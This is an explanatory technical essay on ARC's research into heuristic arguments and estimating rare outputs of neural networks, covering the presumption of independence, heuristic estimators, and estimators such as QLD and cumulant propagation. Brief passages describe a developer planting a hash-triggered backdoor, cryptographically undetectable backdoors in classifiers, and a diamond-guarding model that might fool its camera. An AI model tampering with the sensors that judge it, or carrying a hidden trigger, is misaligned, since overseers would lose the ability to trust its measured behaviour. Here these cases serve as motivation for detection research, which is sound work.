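GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS each rely on an assumption about a region without data, and in tests the assumption was often wrong. ARC, where Wu and Hilton developed GLD and QLD, is interested in such assumptions for a broader reason. When mathematicians can't calculate a quantity, they often estimate it by treating things as independent if they see no connection between them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes turning this habit into a formal method, mainly so that researchers can apply it to neural networks. The presumption of independence is the rule that one estimates $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ as $\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$ when one has no information about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, and revises the estimate if someone points out a connection.

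### An example: counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near $x$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln x$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about $1/\ln^2x$. Summing this over all $x$ below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

The two events are related. If $x$ is odd, so is $x+2$, so both are odd half the time. Independence would make it a quarter, so the estimate has to double. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Two thirds of all numbers are not divisible by 3, so under independence the chance that neither $x$ nor $x+2$ is divisible by 3 would be $4/9$. But this happens only when $x$ leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which is a third of the time, so the estimate has to be multiplied by $3/4$. Each larger prime adds a smaller correction.

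| Divisibility taken into account | Estimated pairs below a million | Error (true number: 8,169) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,250 | 24% too low |
| By 2 | 12,490 | 53% too high |
| By 2 and 3 | 9,370 | 15% too high |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 | 8% too high |
| By every prime | 8,250 | 1% too high |

The correction for divisibility by 2 is valid, but on its own it makes the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues don't expect any method to avoid this. A valid argument can push an estimate in the wrong direction by chance, and someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

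They also separate two sources of uncertainty. One is chance, since a short range of numbers may contain a few more or fewer twin primes than expected. The other is defeasibility, the possibility that a new argument overturns the estimate. For example, the same reasoning applied to $x$ and $x+1$ predicts infinitely many pairs of primes with probability 1, but one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. That probability accounts for chance but not for defeasibility. QLD's standard error has the same limitation, because it measures only sampling noise, not whether the two parts of the activation are independent.

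### Heuristic estimators and their coherence conditions

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues want an analogous program, which they call a heuristic estimator, for arguments that fall short of proof. It takes a precisely defined quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$, and returns a best guess, written $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)$. It always returns a guess, even with no arguments. It doesn't search for arguments itself, so the quality of the guess is limited by the arguments it receives.

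They ask for six properties:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of $aX+bY$ is $a$ times the estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times the estimate of $Y$.
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone with a proof that $X\ge0$ can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument with no bearing on $X$ leaves the estimate of $X$ unchanged.
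- **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument gives a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of the two estimates.

Two of these six properties are informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt, which follows correlations through a calculation step by step, can return a negative estimate for the average of a square. In March 2025, Wu wrote that there was still no satisfactory list of requirements, let alone an estimator that met them.

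They leave open a second problem, which is how an estimator can accept the arguments that mathematicians find convincing without also accepting bad arguments for false conclusions. Because "bad argument" has no definition either, they suggest testing a candidate on quantities for which a large revision would astonish experts, such as the number of twin primes. Once the estimator has been given the standard argument, further arguments should not change its estimate much.

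The case for the programme is that the presumption of independence often works in mathematics. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of a random sample of the unsolved problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia. They warn against taking the figure too seriously. They were judging their own arguments, and nobody can check the answers because the problems are unsolved.

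### QLD as a heuristic argument

Christiano and colleagues credit the basic rule to the mathematician Terence Tao, who also stated a refined version. When events have a known correlation and nobody suspects any others, one should treat them as independent given whatever causes the known correlation. QLD follows a similar pattern. The known correlation is the covariance, which QLD measures and removes by whitening. It then presumes that the two parts of the activation have no other connection. (Within the remainder, QLD keeps every dependence that the sample contains, because it never splits the remainder's 511 dimensions.)

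QLD is not a heuristic estimator in the full sense, because it doesn't satisfy linearity. On any input, exactly one token has the highest logit (ignoring ties), so the probabilities of all 48,262 tokens add up to 1. The conditions on constants and linearity require the estimates to add up to 1 too. Nothing guarantees this for QLD, because it uses a different direction, and so a different set of synthetic activations, for each target token. If it used the same direction for every token, the estimates would add up to 1, because each synthetic activation produces exactly one token. GLD's estimates can also fail to add up to 1. In the artificial case of 48,262 independent, identically distributed logits, its normal fit overestimated every token's probability by 16%, so the estimates added up to 1.16.

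QLD also cannot incorporate a new argument. Suppose someone notices that the two parts share a scale, as in the earlier example where 1% of inputs have a scale of 3 and recombination gives an estimate 36 times too low. Under Tao's refined rule, they would presume independence only among inputs with the same scale. A sample of 65,536 contains about 655 large-scale inputs. Pairing their parts only with each other gives about 430,000 combinations, of which about 180 produce the target, and the estimate is then correct. But this would be a new estimator, written by someone who already knew about the scale. In Wu's account, a specialised method of this kind has its arguments built in.

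### Deduction and induction

The larger difference is where the distribution comes from. Wu calls reasoning deductive if it works out a quantity from the structure of the thing itself, and inductive if it generalises from observed cases. A circuit's definition determines general facts about it, which in turn determine its output on each input. Deductive reasoning follows this order. When we reason inductively, we observe some of the outputs, infer that a general fact lies behind them, and use that fact to predict the rest.

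Suppose a circuit takes 20 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and someone runs it on 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and gets 1 every time. An inductive estimate of the share of inputs that give 1 is close to 100%. A purely deductive estimator would start from 50% and rise only to 50.005%, because it would treat the 100 runs as known terms in a very long sum, with no argument connecting them to the other inputs.

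Using deduction alone is plainly a worse way to get the right answer, and Christiano and colleagues agree that samples can be much more convincing than a heuristic argument. They concentrate on deduction because researchers have done less to formalise it, because it seems more likely than reasoning in general to follow simple principles, and because a sample doesn't show why the circuit behaves as it does. Banning randomness wouldn't exclude induction, since a fixed list of random-looking inputs supports the same inference.

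QLD is mostly inductive. Wu describes activation extrapolation as a hybrid that estimates the distribution of activations or logits from samples and uses deduction only for the last step. That step is substantial in QLD because it computes the acceptance region exactly from the unembedding matrix. GLD uses only the output logits and none of the model's weights.

Christiano and colleagues point out that sampling gives the same estimate for a circuit after someone deliberately scrambles it, provided that the outputs stay the same. QLD's estimate likewise wouldn't change if someone replaced every layer of a transformer below the final activation with an unreadable program that computed the same activations. GLD's estimate wouldn't change even if the unembedding matrix were unreadable too. But a deductive argument about the original layers would no longer apply, and finding a new one would require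 unscrambling the program.

### The hash function example

Importance sampling needs to find inputs that produce the rare output, but Wu and Hilton describe a model for which this is computationally infeasible. The model outputs the hash of its input under SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Because the bits look random, the probability of any chosen output is still easy to estimate.

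Christiano and colleagues use a heuristic argument to estimate the probability that all 256 output bits are zero. They start with random input bits and go through the calculation one operation at a time, treating the inputs of each operation as independent. Under this assumption, essentially every intermediate value is uniformly random, and so is each output bit. Treating the output bits as independent of one another gives a probability of $2^{-256}$, or about $8.6\times10^{-78}$.

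Chance still matters if the inputs are only 256 bits long. There are then as many possible inputs as outputs, and the probability that at least one input gives all zeros is about $1-1/e$, or 63%. If none does, the true probability is zero. With 512-bit inputs, around $2^{256}$ should give all zeros, and the true probability should differ from the estimate by only about one part in $2^{128}$.

This is good evidence for the presumption of independence but weaker evidence for deduction. A tester who knew nothing about SHA-256 could run it on 65,536 random inputs, measure how often each output bit is zero, and multiply the 256 frequencies. The result would usually be within about 6% of $2^{-256}$. The tester would need deduction to notice if someone had added an exception to the code that the samples were unlikely to trigger.

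A fit chosen for convenience can also be badly wrong. Suppose the target's logit difference is the number of zero bits minus 255.5, so that the model outputs the target only when all 256 bits are zero. GLD's normal curve would give a probability of about $2\times10^{-57}$, which is $10^{20}$ times too high, even though the bits behave as if they were independent.

A model can also be unsafe even when its estimated probability of misbehaviour is low and correct. A malicious developer could pick an input, compute its hash, and build a model that misbehaves whenever the input has that hash. The probability of misbehaviour on a random input would be around $2^{-256}$, but the developer could cause it at any time with the chosen input.

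### When should one give up the presumption in a trained network?

Christiano and colleagues say that an argument raising the estimate for SHA-256 from $2^{-256}$ to $2^{-128}$ would be a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of code-breaking. The presumption of independence is credible for SHA-256 because its designers tried to remove all exploitable structure and other experts have looked for what they missed. Training a neural network, by contrast, creates structure by adjusting the weights until the network's parts work together.

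A network's low loss is already evidence of structure that an independence assumption misses. Guessing uniformly among 48,262 tokens gives an average loss of 10.8 (the natural logarithm of 48,262), and even a small trained language model does far better. We would not expect this if we presumed independence everywhere in the network. Wu relates this to the mathematician Timothy Gowers's "no-coincidence principle", which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If a network performs far better than a random function of the same size could, some structure must explain it.

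That shows only that correlations exist somewhere in the network, not that they affect a particular rare output. A mismatch between estimates and counts is the most direct sign that they do. Two examples from Christiano and colleagues show how a mismatch can lead to the missing argument.

The first concerns the equation $a^3+b^3=c^3$. If we presume independence, we expect infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, about three of them among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so the result is suspicious but not decisive. An algebraic argument settles the question by showing that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The estimated probability that a solution exists then drops from 1 to 0.

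The other example is closer to QLD's problems. The task is to estimate the total weight of all routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, where a route's weight is the product of the weights of its links. One method draws links at random in proportion to their weights and treats "exactly one link leaves each point" and "exactly one link enters each point" as independent. This works well for many networks, but when the weights are heavy-tailed it does worse than a much cruder method, because a very heavy link is often drawn twice and then both conditions fail together. Presuming independence only among draws without repeats typically gives a much better estimate.

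A tester could do the same with QLD by comparing its estimates for more common tokens with actual counts. Where they disagree, the tester could look for a cause, such as a shared scale. This comparison would only cover dependence that already matters for those tokens. An explanation found in the weights could apply more widely, because it would show under what conditions the dependence arises.

Failing to find a correlation is weak evidence that there is none. Wu notes that in some settings, people can insert cryptographically undetectable backdoors into a classifier, which no feasible search of the finished weights would find. He proposes following the training process instead. A random initial network needs no explanation, and each training step changes it only slightly, so one might build up the argument alongside the weights. He also sets a weaker goal, asking only for arguments that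 cover the structure the model itself relies on. Wu says that any hope of using heuristic arguments on worst-case alignment problems depends on this being possible, but he does not demonstrate that it is.

ARC's Eric Neyman has turned part of this hope into a precise conjecture, which Wu sets out. It concerns reversible circuits, which map $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits and never send two inputs to the same output. Some of these circuits have the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. A random rearrangement of all the inputs has this property with probability about $e^{-2^n}$, which for $n=10$ is about $2\times10^{-445}$. According to the conjecture, an efficient checking program exists that accepts every circuit with the property when given the right short hint, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. Every circuit with this unlikely property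 would then have structure that a short hint can describe. Neyman says a disproof might cause the group to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in this sense.

### Unpredictable errors

There is no complete definition of a good heuristic estimator, but we can still propose further properties it should have. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised the estimate.

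The running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. Before any calculation, we treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the best guess is $20\times4.5=90$. The sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, which raises the guess to 90.5. The sixth digit of $\sqrt{102}$ is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true value of 78. Before calculating each digit, we could not have predicted whether it would raise or lower the guess.

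The simplest formal version is called iterated estimation. For a set of arguments $\Pi$ and a smaller set $\Pi'$ contained in it,

$$\mathbb{G}\bigl(\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\,\big|\,\Pi'\bigr)=\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi').$$

The estimator's current estimate must equal its estimate of the value it would give with more arguments. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that no other estimate based on some or all of the same arguments helps predict the error.

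Christiano and colleagues found two problems with these conditions. A program could satisfy iterated estimation just by detecting expressions of the form $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)$ and returning the required answer as a special case. The conditions also concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, which makes them hard to use for designing an estimator that doesn't exist yet.

They therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with an average over a known distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of problems. An estimator $f$ is accurate with respect to a predictor $X$ if

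$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[(Y-f(Y))\,X\bigr]=0.$$

With $X=1$, this means that the errors average to zero. With other predictors, it means that adding a multiple of $X$ to the estimate can't improve it. They tested this idea on two problems.

The first task is to estimate the average product of several jointly normal variables. For four variables with mean zero and covariances $\sigma_{ij}$, the exact answer is $\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}+\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}+\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}$, with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. With 20 variables there are 654,729,075 terms, so an efficient estimator has to avoid the full sum. Christiano and colleagues proved that computing an accurate linear estimator, the simplest kind, is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a system of logical constraints, a problem with no known efficient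 method. They conjecture that accurate nonlinear estimators are intractable too. Approximately accurate estimators can be computed efficiently under certain assumptions about the predictors, but they left the general case open.

The second problem is to estimate the permanent of a matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row and column gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, it is $ad+bc$. Here linear regression did give them an estimator that is accurate with respect to three predictors, but they still regard the problem as a barrier to accuracy. A regression only has to be right on average, so it can give a negative estimate for a matrix with no negative entries. The permanent of such a matrix can't be negative, so the estimate would violate respect for proofs.

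They rejected accuracy as the way to formalise unpredictable errors because they ran into barriers in both problems, even with small and simple sets of arguments. How to formalise unpredictable errors correctly remains open.

The low probability estimators show another weakness of accuracy. The best constant under the Itakura–Saito loss is the average of the true probabilities, so its errors average exactly zero, although it contains no information about any individual target. Wu and Hilton's fit $q=ax^c+b$ goes further. At the minimum of the loss, the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are zero, which means that

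$$\sum\frac{p-q}{q^2}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum\frac{(p-q)\,x^c}{q^2}=0,$$

where $p$ is the true probability and each sum runs over the targets used in the fit. These are accuracy conditions with $1/q^2$ and $x^c/q^2$ as predictors, and the exponent $c$ adds a third. QLD's fitted estimates on the 2-layer model satisfied such conditions, and their average loss was still equivalent to every estimate being 21 times too high. QLD's raw estimates don't even have unpredictable errors, because anyone who has seen Parulekar and Liu's results can predict that an estimate for a very rare token is probably too high.

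### What an estimate explains

Christiano and colleagues argued in 2022 that a heuristic argument, unlike a sample, can show why something is true. They can't define this kind of explanation precisely, but they compare it to what one learns from a short proof. A proof that a circuit always outputs 1 identifies the features responsible, so it also shows how to change the circuit without losing the property. A thousand runs that all output 1 make the property likely but don't explain why it holds.

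They suggest scoring an explanation by the surprise that remains after it is given, plus the surprise in the explanation itself. Suppose a circuit with ten input bits outputs 1 on all 1,024 possible inputs. If each output were a coin toss, the probability of this would be $2^{-1024}$. Running all the inputs proves the claim but explains nothing, because it replaces one large coincidence with 1,024 small ones. Pointing out that the last gate computes "$A$ or not $A$" removes the surprise in a single line. Their rough formula for the quality of an explanation is $\log\mathbb{G}(\varphi\mid\pi)-|\pi|$, where $\varphi$ is the claim and $\pi$ is an argument of length $|\pi|$. They regard length as only a crude measure of how surprising an argument is.

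By this standard, GLD explains very little. Its mean and standard deviation describe how far the target usually is from being the output, but not what in the network causes that gap. QLD explains somewhat more, since it identifies a direction in activation space and derives from the unembedding matrix which activations would produce the target. It doesn't explain why the activations vary as they do along that direction, or show whether any input could produce the combinations it counts. If an earlier layer changed, neither method could predict the new probability without new samples.

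For some purposes, the reasons behind an estimate matter more than the estimate itself. Wu gives the example of a model that guards a diamond and is judged by whether a camera still shows the diamond at the end of the day. The camera would also show a diamond if someone had put a picture of one in front of the lens. The proposal is to find an argument that explains why the camera shows the diamond during training, then check whether the same argument predicts that it will do so after a new plan. If it doesn't, the plan may work by tampering with the camera. A fitted distribution of camera images would not help, because a real diamond and a picture produce the same images. Wu concedes that the check would also raise false alarms about harmless plans that work in a new way.

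In the technical sense used here, an argument can be an "explanation" even if no one understands it. Wu expects that an argument accounting for a capable model's performance will be about as large as the model itself, and that a program will read it rather than a person.

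## Can the output distribution be worked out from the weights instead of fitted to samples?

GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS all start by running the model on random inputs and recording values near the end of the network. A more deductive estimator would start with a formula for the input distribution and use the weights to calculate how each layer changes it. Researchers at ARC have done this for networks with random weights, where it is far more efficient than sampling under the right conditions. Nobody has yet made it work well on a trained transformer.

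### Layer-by-layer activation modelling

Mark Xu sets out the general recipe in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). He considers a model $M$ together with a catastrophe detector $C$, a second network that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Because $M$ feeds into $C$, the two form one larger network with a yes-or-no output. Estimating how often it returns 1 takes four steps:

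1. Choose a family of probability distributions for the activations at each layer, such as all Gaussians. ("Activations" here means the internal values at any layer, not only the last.)
2. Describe the input distribution by a member of the family.
3. Work out what the next layer does to that distribution. The result usually falls outside the family, so replace it with the member that fits best.
4. Repeat step 3 up to the last layer and read off the probability of a 1.

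Wu calls estimators of this type deduction-projection estimators. The deduction is the calculation through a layer, and the projection is the refit.

The choice of family determines how much information each refit loses. With finite lists of inputs, the refit loses nothing, but the method is then the same as running the model on those inputs. With Gaussians, the method describes each layer by a mean for every neuron and a covariance for every pair of neurons.

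Xu's third option describes an activation as a sum of feature vectors whose strengths vary independently. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when the output is extreme in 20 particular directions at once, and a separate feature, active on 1% of inputs, causes each extreme. The estimated probability is then $0.01^{20}=10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling. The difficulty is finding the right features. Xu would choose them to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. But this divergence averages over typical behaviour, so a feature that matters only in catastrophes hardly affects it. Xu leaves open which measure should replace it.

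### A Gaussian passing through one layer

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple function to each coordinate, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix step is easy to handle because if $x$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $Wx$ is exactly Gaussian with mean $W\mu$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$.

ReLU breaks the normal shape, but its output still has a simple mean and variance. For a neuron whose value $z$ before the ReLU has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the output $y=\max(z,0)$ satisfies

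$$\mathbb{E}[y]=m\,\Phi(r)+s\,\varphi(r),\qquad \mathbb{E}[y^2]=(m^2+s^2)\,\Phi(r)+m\,s\,\varphi(r),\qquad r=\frac{m}{s},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(r)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $r$. The variance is $\mathbb{E}[y^2]-\mathbb{E}[y]^2$. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, also derive the covariance between two neurons after ReLU and several other functions.

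Suppose two neurons compute $z_1=0.6x_1+0.8x_2$ and $z_2=-0.6x_1-0.8x_2$ from independent standard normal inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard normal because $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$, and $z_2=-z_1$. After the ReLU, each output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, and their covariance is $-0.159$.

Xu's Gaussian version then replaces the true distribution with the Gaussian that has the same means, variances and covariance. Among all Gaussians, this one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. The table shows the resulting errors.

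| Quantity | True value | Gaussian refit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each output | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Variance of each output | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Chance that the first output is negative | 0 | 25% |
| Chance that the first output exceeds 4 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | $3.5\times10^{-10}$ |
| Chance that both outputs are positive | 0 | 53% |

The refit underestimates the probability of the large output by a factor of about 92,000. It also assigns a probability of 53% to an event that no input can cause.

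These errors matter less if the next layer adds many such outputs. A single ReLU output has a skewness of 1.64. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds 256 independent outputs, each multiplied by an independent random normal weight. The total typically has a skewness of about 0.025, partly because positive and negative weights cancel. Treating this total as normal changes the probability of exceeding 5 standard deviations by a factor of about 1.7, according to Cramér's leading-order formula.

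### Carrying cumulants forward

The estimator can correct for the remaining skewness if it carries more than the mean and covariance from layer to layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this with cumulants, an approach called cumulant propagation that goes back to ARC's 2022 work on the presumption of independence. (The first author is Wilson Wu. Gabriel Wu is the one who worked on QLD.)

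The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate matrix multiplications with a function such as ReLU and have no attention or LayerNorm. Every layer has $n$ neurons. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the weights are independent normal numbers with variance $2/n$, a standard choice for initializing a network before training. The task is to estimate one such network's average output over all inputs, given its weights.

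The algorithm carries all cumulants up to some order $K$, including joint cumulants, which describe how several neurons vary together. The covariance of two neurons is a joint cumulant of order 2. With $K=2$ the algorithm is close to Xu's Gaussian version, and with $K=3$ it also tracks one number for every triple of neurons. A matrix multiplication transforms these numbers exactly:

$$\kappa[Z_i,Z_j,Z_k]=\sum_{a,b,c}W_{ia}W_{jb}W_{kc}\,\kappa[X_a,X_b,X_c]$$

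For the ReLU step, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other when the input is normal. For a standard normal input,

$$\text{ReLU}(z)=0.399+0.5\,z+0.199\,(z^2-1)-0.017\,(z^4-6z^2+3)+\cdots$$

Given such a series, one can write the cumulants after the ReLU in terms of those before it. If two neurons are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, for instance, the covariance of their outputs is

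$$0.25\,\rho+0.080\,\rho^2+0.007\,\rho^4+\cdots$$

The algorithm keeps only the leading terms of such sums. In a random network of width 256, two different neurons typically have a correlation of about $1/16$, so the $\rho^2$ term adds only 2% and dropping it causes little error. But for the variance of a single neuron, $\rho=1$, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of 0.341. A wider network doesn't reduce this error.

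Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants that include the same neuron more than once, which lets them calculate the variances exactly when $K=2$. When $K$ is odd, they also carry one extra number that summarises part of the next order. When they removed both corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

Higher-order cumulants take a lot of memory and computation. At width 256, the third-order cumulants form a table of 16.8 million entries, 2.8 million of them distinct. For width $n$ and order $K$ of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues found a factorised form that stores the same information in about $n^{K-1}$ numbers instead of $n^K$. It gives the same answer and reduces computation by a factor of about $n$.

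### Accuracy on random networks

Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reach a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Each run takes about $n^2$ operations, so the total is of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, basic cumulant propagation also achieves an error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The factorised version takes time of order only $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, so at any fixed depth it takes less time than sampling if the network is wide enough.

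The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to it. It describes the average error over randomly chosen weights, so the error for a particular network could be much larger. It also concerns the average output, not the probability of a rare one.

To test the method on ReLU networks, they measured true averages with $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) samples. At width 256, the factorised versions compared with sampling as follows:

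| Hidden layers | Mean squared error at equal compute |
|---|---|
| 1 | zero (the calculation is exact) |
| 2 | about 1,000 times lower than sampling |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | higher than sampling once $K$ reaches 4 |

Sampling's mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so sampling would need 100 times the compute, measured in arithmetic operations, to match an error 100 times lower. The method generally did worse when measured by running time, although it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their unoptimised code. They found similar results with tanh and with GELU, the activation function in the test bed's transformers.

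The error fell in proportion to $1/n^K$ for networks of large width $n$, as the theory predicts, but in narrow ones a higher $K$ sometimes increased it. The error also grew roughly in proportion to $L^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that it is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. With $K=3$, doubling the depth would raise this bound eightfold, and doubling the width as well would cancel the increase. Sampling avoids this problem because each run is exact at any depth. Hanin's *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2024) arrives at the same ratio, $L/n$, as the effective depth of a random network, but it studies a different distribution, the one that random weights produce for fixed inputs.

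ARC is now running a public contest to improve on these estimators, with prizes of at least $100,000, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, a depth-to-width ratio of 1/8. Entrants reported in their write-ups that sampling-based methods had the best raw scores and that errors in purely analytic methods built up over the 32 layers. The second phase, open until 17 October 2026, uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. That lowers the ratio to 1/64, which under the conjecture would reduce the error at $K=3$ by a factor of about 500. The compute budget in each phase is enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

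### Rare events in random networks

Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of a rare event, an input above 3. For a network of width 256 with three ReLU layers followed by the threshold, the estimate with $K=3$ took about as much compute as 5,695 sampled runs.

With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about $1.8\times10^{-4}$. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around $1.8\times10^{-6}$. To match that accuracy, sampling would need about 6 million runs, or 1,100 times the compute. Cumulant propagation outperformed all the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly $10^{-8}$.

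One alternative, which is almost the same as GLD and uses a mean and variance measured from samples, beat both plain sampling and a constant guess of zero. Adding a sampled third cumulant improved the estimates, and calculating all three cumulants from the weights gave the best results. Calculating only the mean and variance from the weights made little difference to the GLD-like method. Its error came mostly from ignoring skewness and higher cumulants.

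A correction for skewness has limits too. If $\gamma$ is the skewness and the threshold is $t$ standard deviations above the mean, the third cumulant changes the normal estimate from $Q(t)$ to

$$Q(t)+\frac{\gamma}{6}\,(t^2-1)\,\varphi(t).$$

In the earlier example of a gamma distribution with skewness 0.1 and a threshold of 5 standard deviations, the plain normal estimate was nearly 6 times too low. The correction raises it from $2.9\times10^{-7}$ to $8.8\times10^{-7}$, which is still about 1.9 times too low. For the flipped distribution, with skewness $-0.1$, the corrected estimate is $-3.1\times10^{-7}$. The estimate can be negative because a short list of cumulants may not match any real distribution. Far enough into the tail, none of the methods Wu and colleagues tested did much better than guessing zero.

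Their error measure also penalizes underestimates less than the Itakura–Saito loss does. They divided the root mean squared error by the root mean squared probability, so an estimate of zero scores 100% and one that is ten times too low scores 90%. An error under 30% is still good by either measure, and far better than QLD or GA-AMLS achieved on the transformers. But random MLPs with Gaussian inputs are a much easier case, so we can conclude little about the methods from this comparison.

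### Why randomness helps, and what training changes

In a wide random network, it is reasonable to assume by default that neurons are nearly independent. Each neuron sums many contributions, none of them dominant, so its value is close to normal. The weights were drawn independently of the values they multiply, so small correlations between neurons enter the sum with random signs and mostly cancel. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes that such a network also has no structure that an estimator would need a hint about.

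This reason for ignoring correlations no longer holds after training. Suppose 256 neurons each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.05. If a neuron in the next layer adds them with weights of $1/16$ and random signs, its variance is about 1. If training gives all the weights the same sign, the variance is $1+255\times0.05\approx13.8$. Covariance propagation can account for this increase, because it depends only on correlations between pairs. But training can also produce a neuron that responds to a particular combination of ten others, and a layer of 256 has far too many groups of ten to track.

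Xu makes a similar argument with logical formulas. A formula might have 100 clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three true-or-false conditions holds. A random assignment of the variables satisfies each clause with probability $7/8$. If the clauses were independent, a random assignment would satisfy all of them with probability $(7/8)^{100}\approx1.6\times10^{-6}$, which is also the exact average over random formulas. But if one variable being true is enough to satisfy 20 of the clauses, the estimate should be about seven times higher. And the average over random formulas is no guide if someone selected the formula to be easy to satisfy, and a trained network resembles a formula selected in this way.

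This is consistent with the failure of Gabriel Wu and Hilton's covariance propagation on trained transformers. Parulekar and Liu also point out that the new guarantees cover only random MLPs and input distributions given by a formula. Ordinary text has no such formula, and Wu and colleagues say that handling input distributions that can only be sampled from is an open problem.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan for trained networks resembles Gabriel Wu's proposal to build up an argument alongside the weights. The estimator would receive "advice" about which higher-order patterns to track, and the advice would change a little with every training step. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this to a proof by induction. The random network is the base case, which ARC has handled for wide networks, and the update rule is the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much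 harder. The advice could be a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained weights look like a random draw, though ARC doubts that this works as stated.

The plan is based on a broad conjecture that, given the training history, a calculation from the weights can match any sampling method. *ARC progress update matching sampling* includes importance sampling and other sophisticated methods in this claim. These methods beat plain sampling by exploiting structure in the network, and in principle a deductive estimator could exploit the same structure. On the transformer test bed, however, no deductive estimator has yet captured the structure that importance sampling exploited.

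### Problems with modelling one layer at a time

Xu considers his own recipe fundamentally flawed in two ways, even before training comes in.

Each refit discards how the network computed a value, which can make the estimate wrong. Suppose a function $h$ returns 0 or 1 in a way that looks random. The first layer passes on $x$ together with $h(x)$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. But a simple description of the first layer's output can't express the complicated link between $x$ and $h(x)$, so it treats $h(x)$ as a coin toss independent of $x$ and gives an estimate of 0.5. To avoid this error, the estimator would have to detect that both layers do the same computation, which requires modeling all the layers together.

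The other flaw is that the refit can assign probability to combinations of values that no input produces. In the ReLU example, it gave 53% probability to both outputs being positive. If a later layer fired only when both were positive, its estimated probability of firing would be 53%, but the true probability would be zero. More generally, a network could check its own activations for consistency, and modelled activations might fail checks that real ones would always pass.

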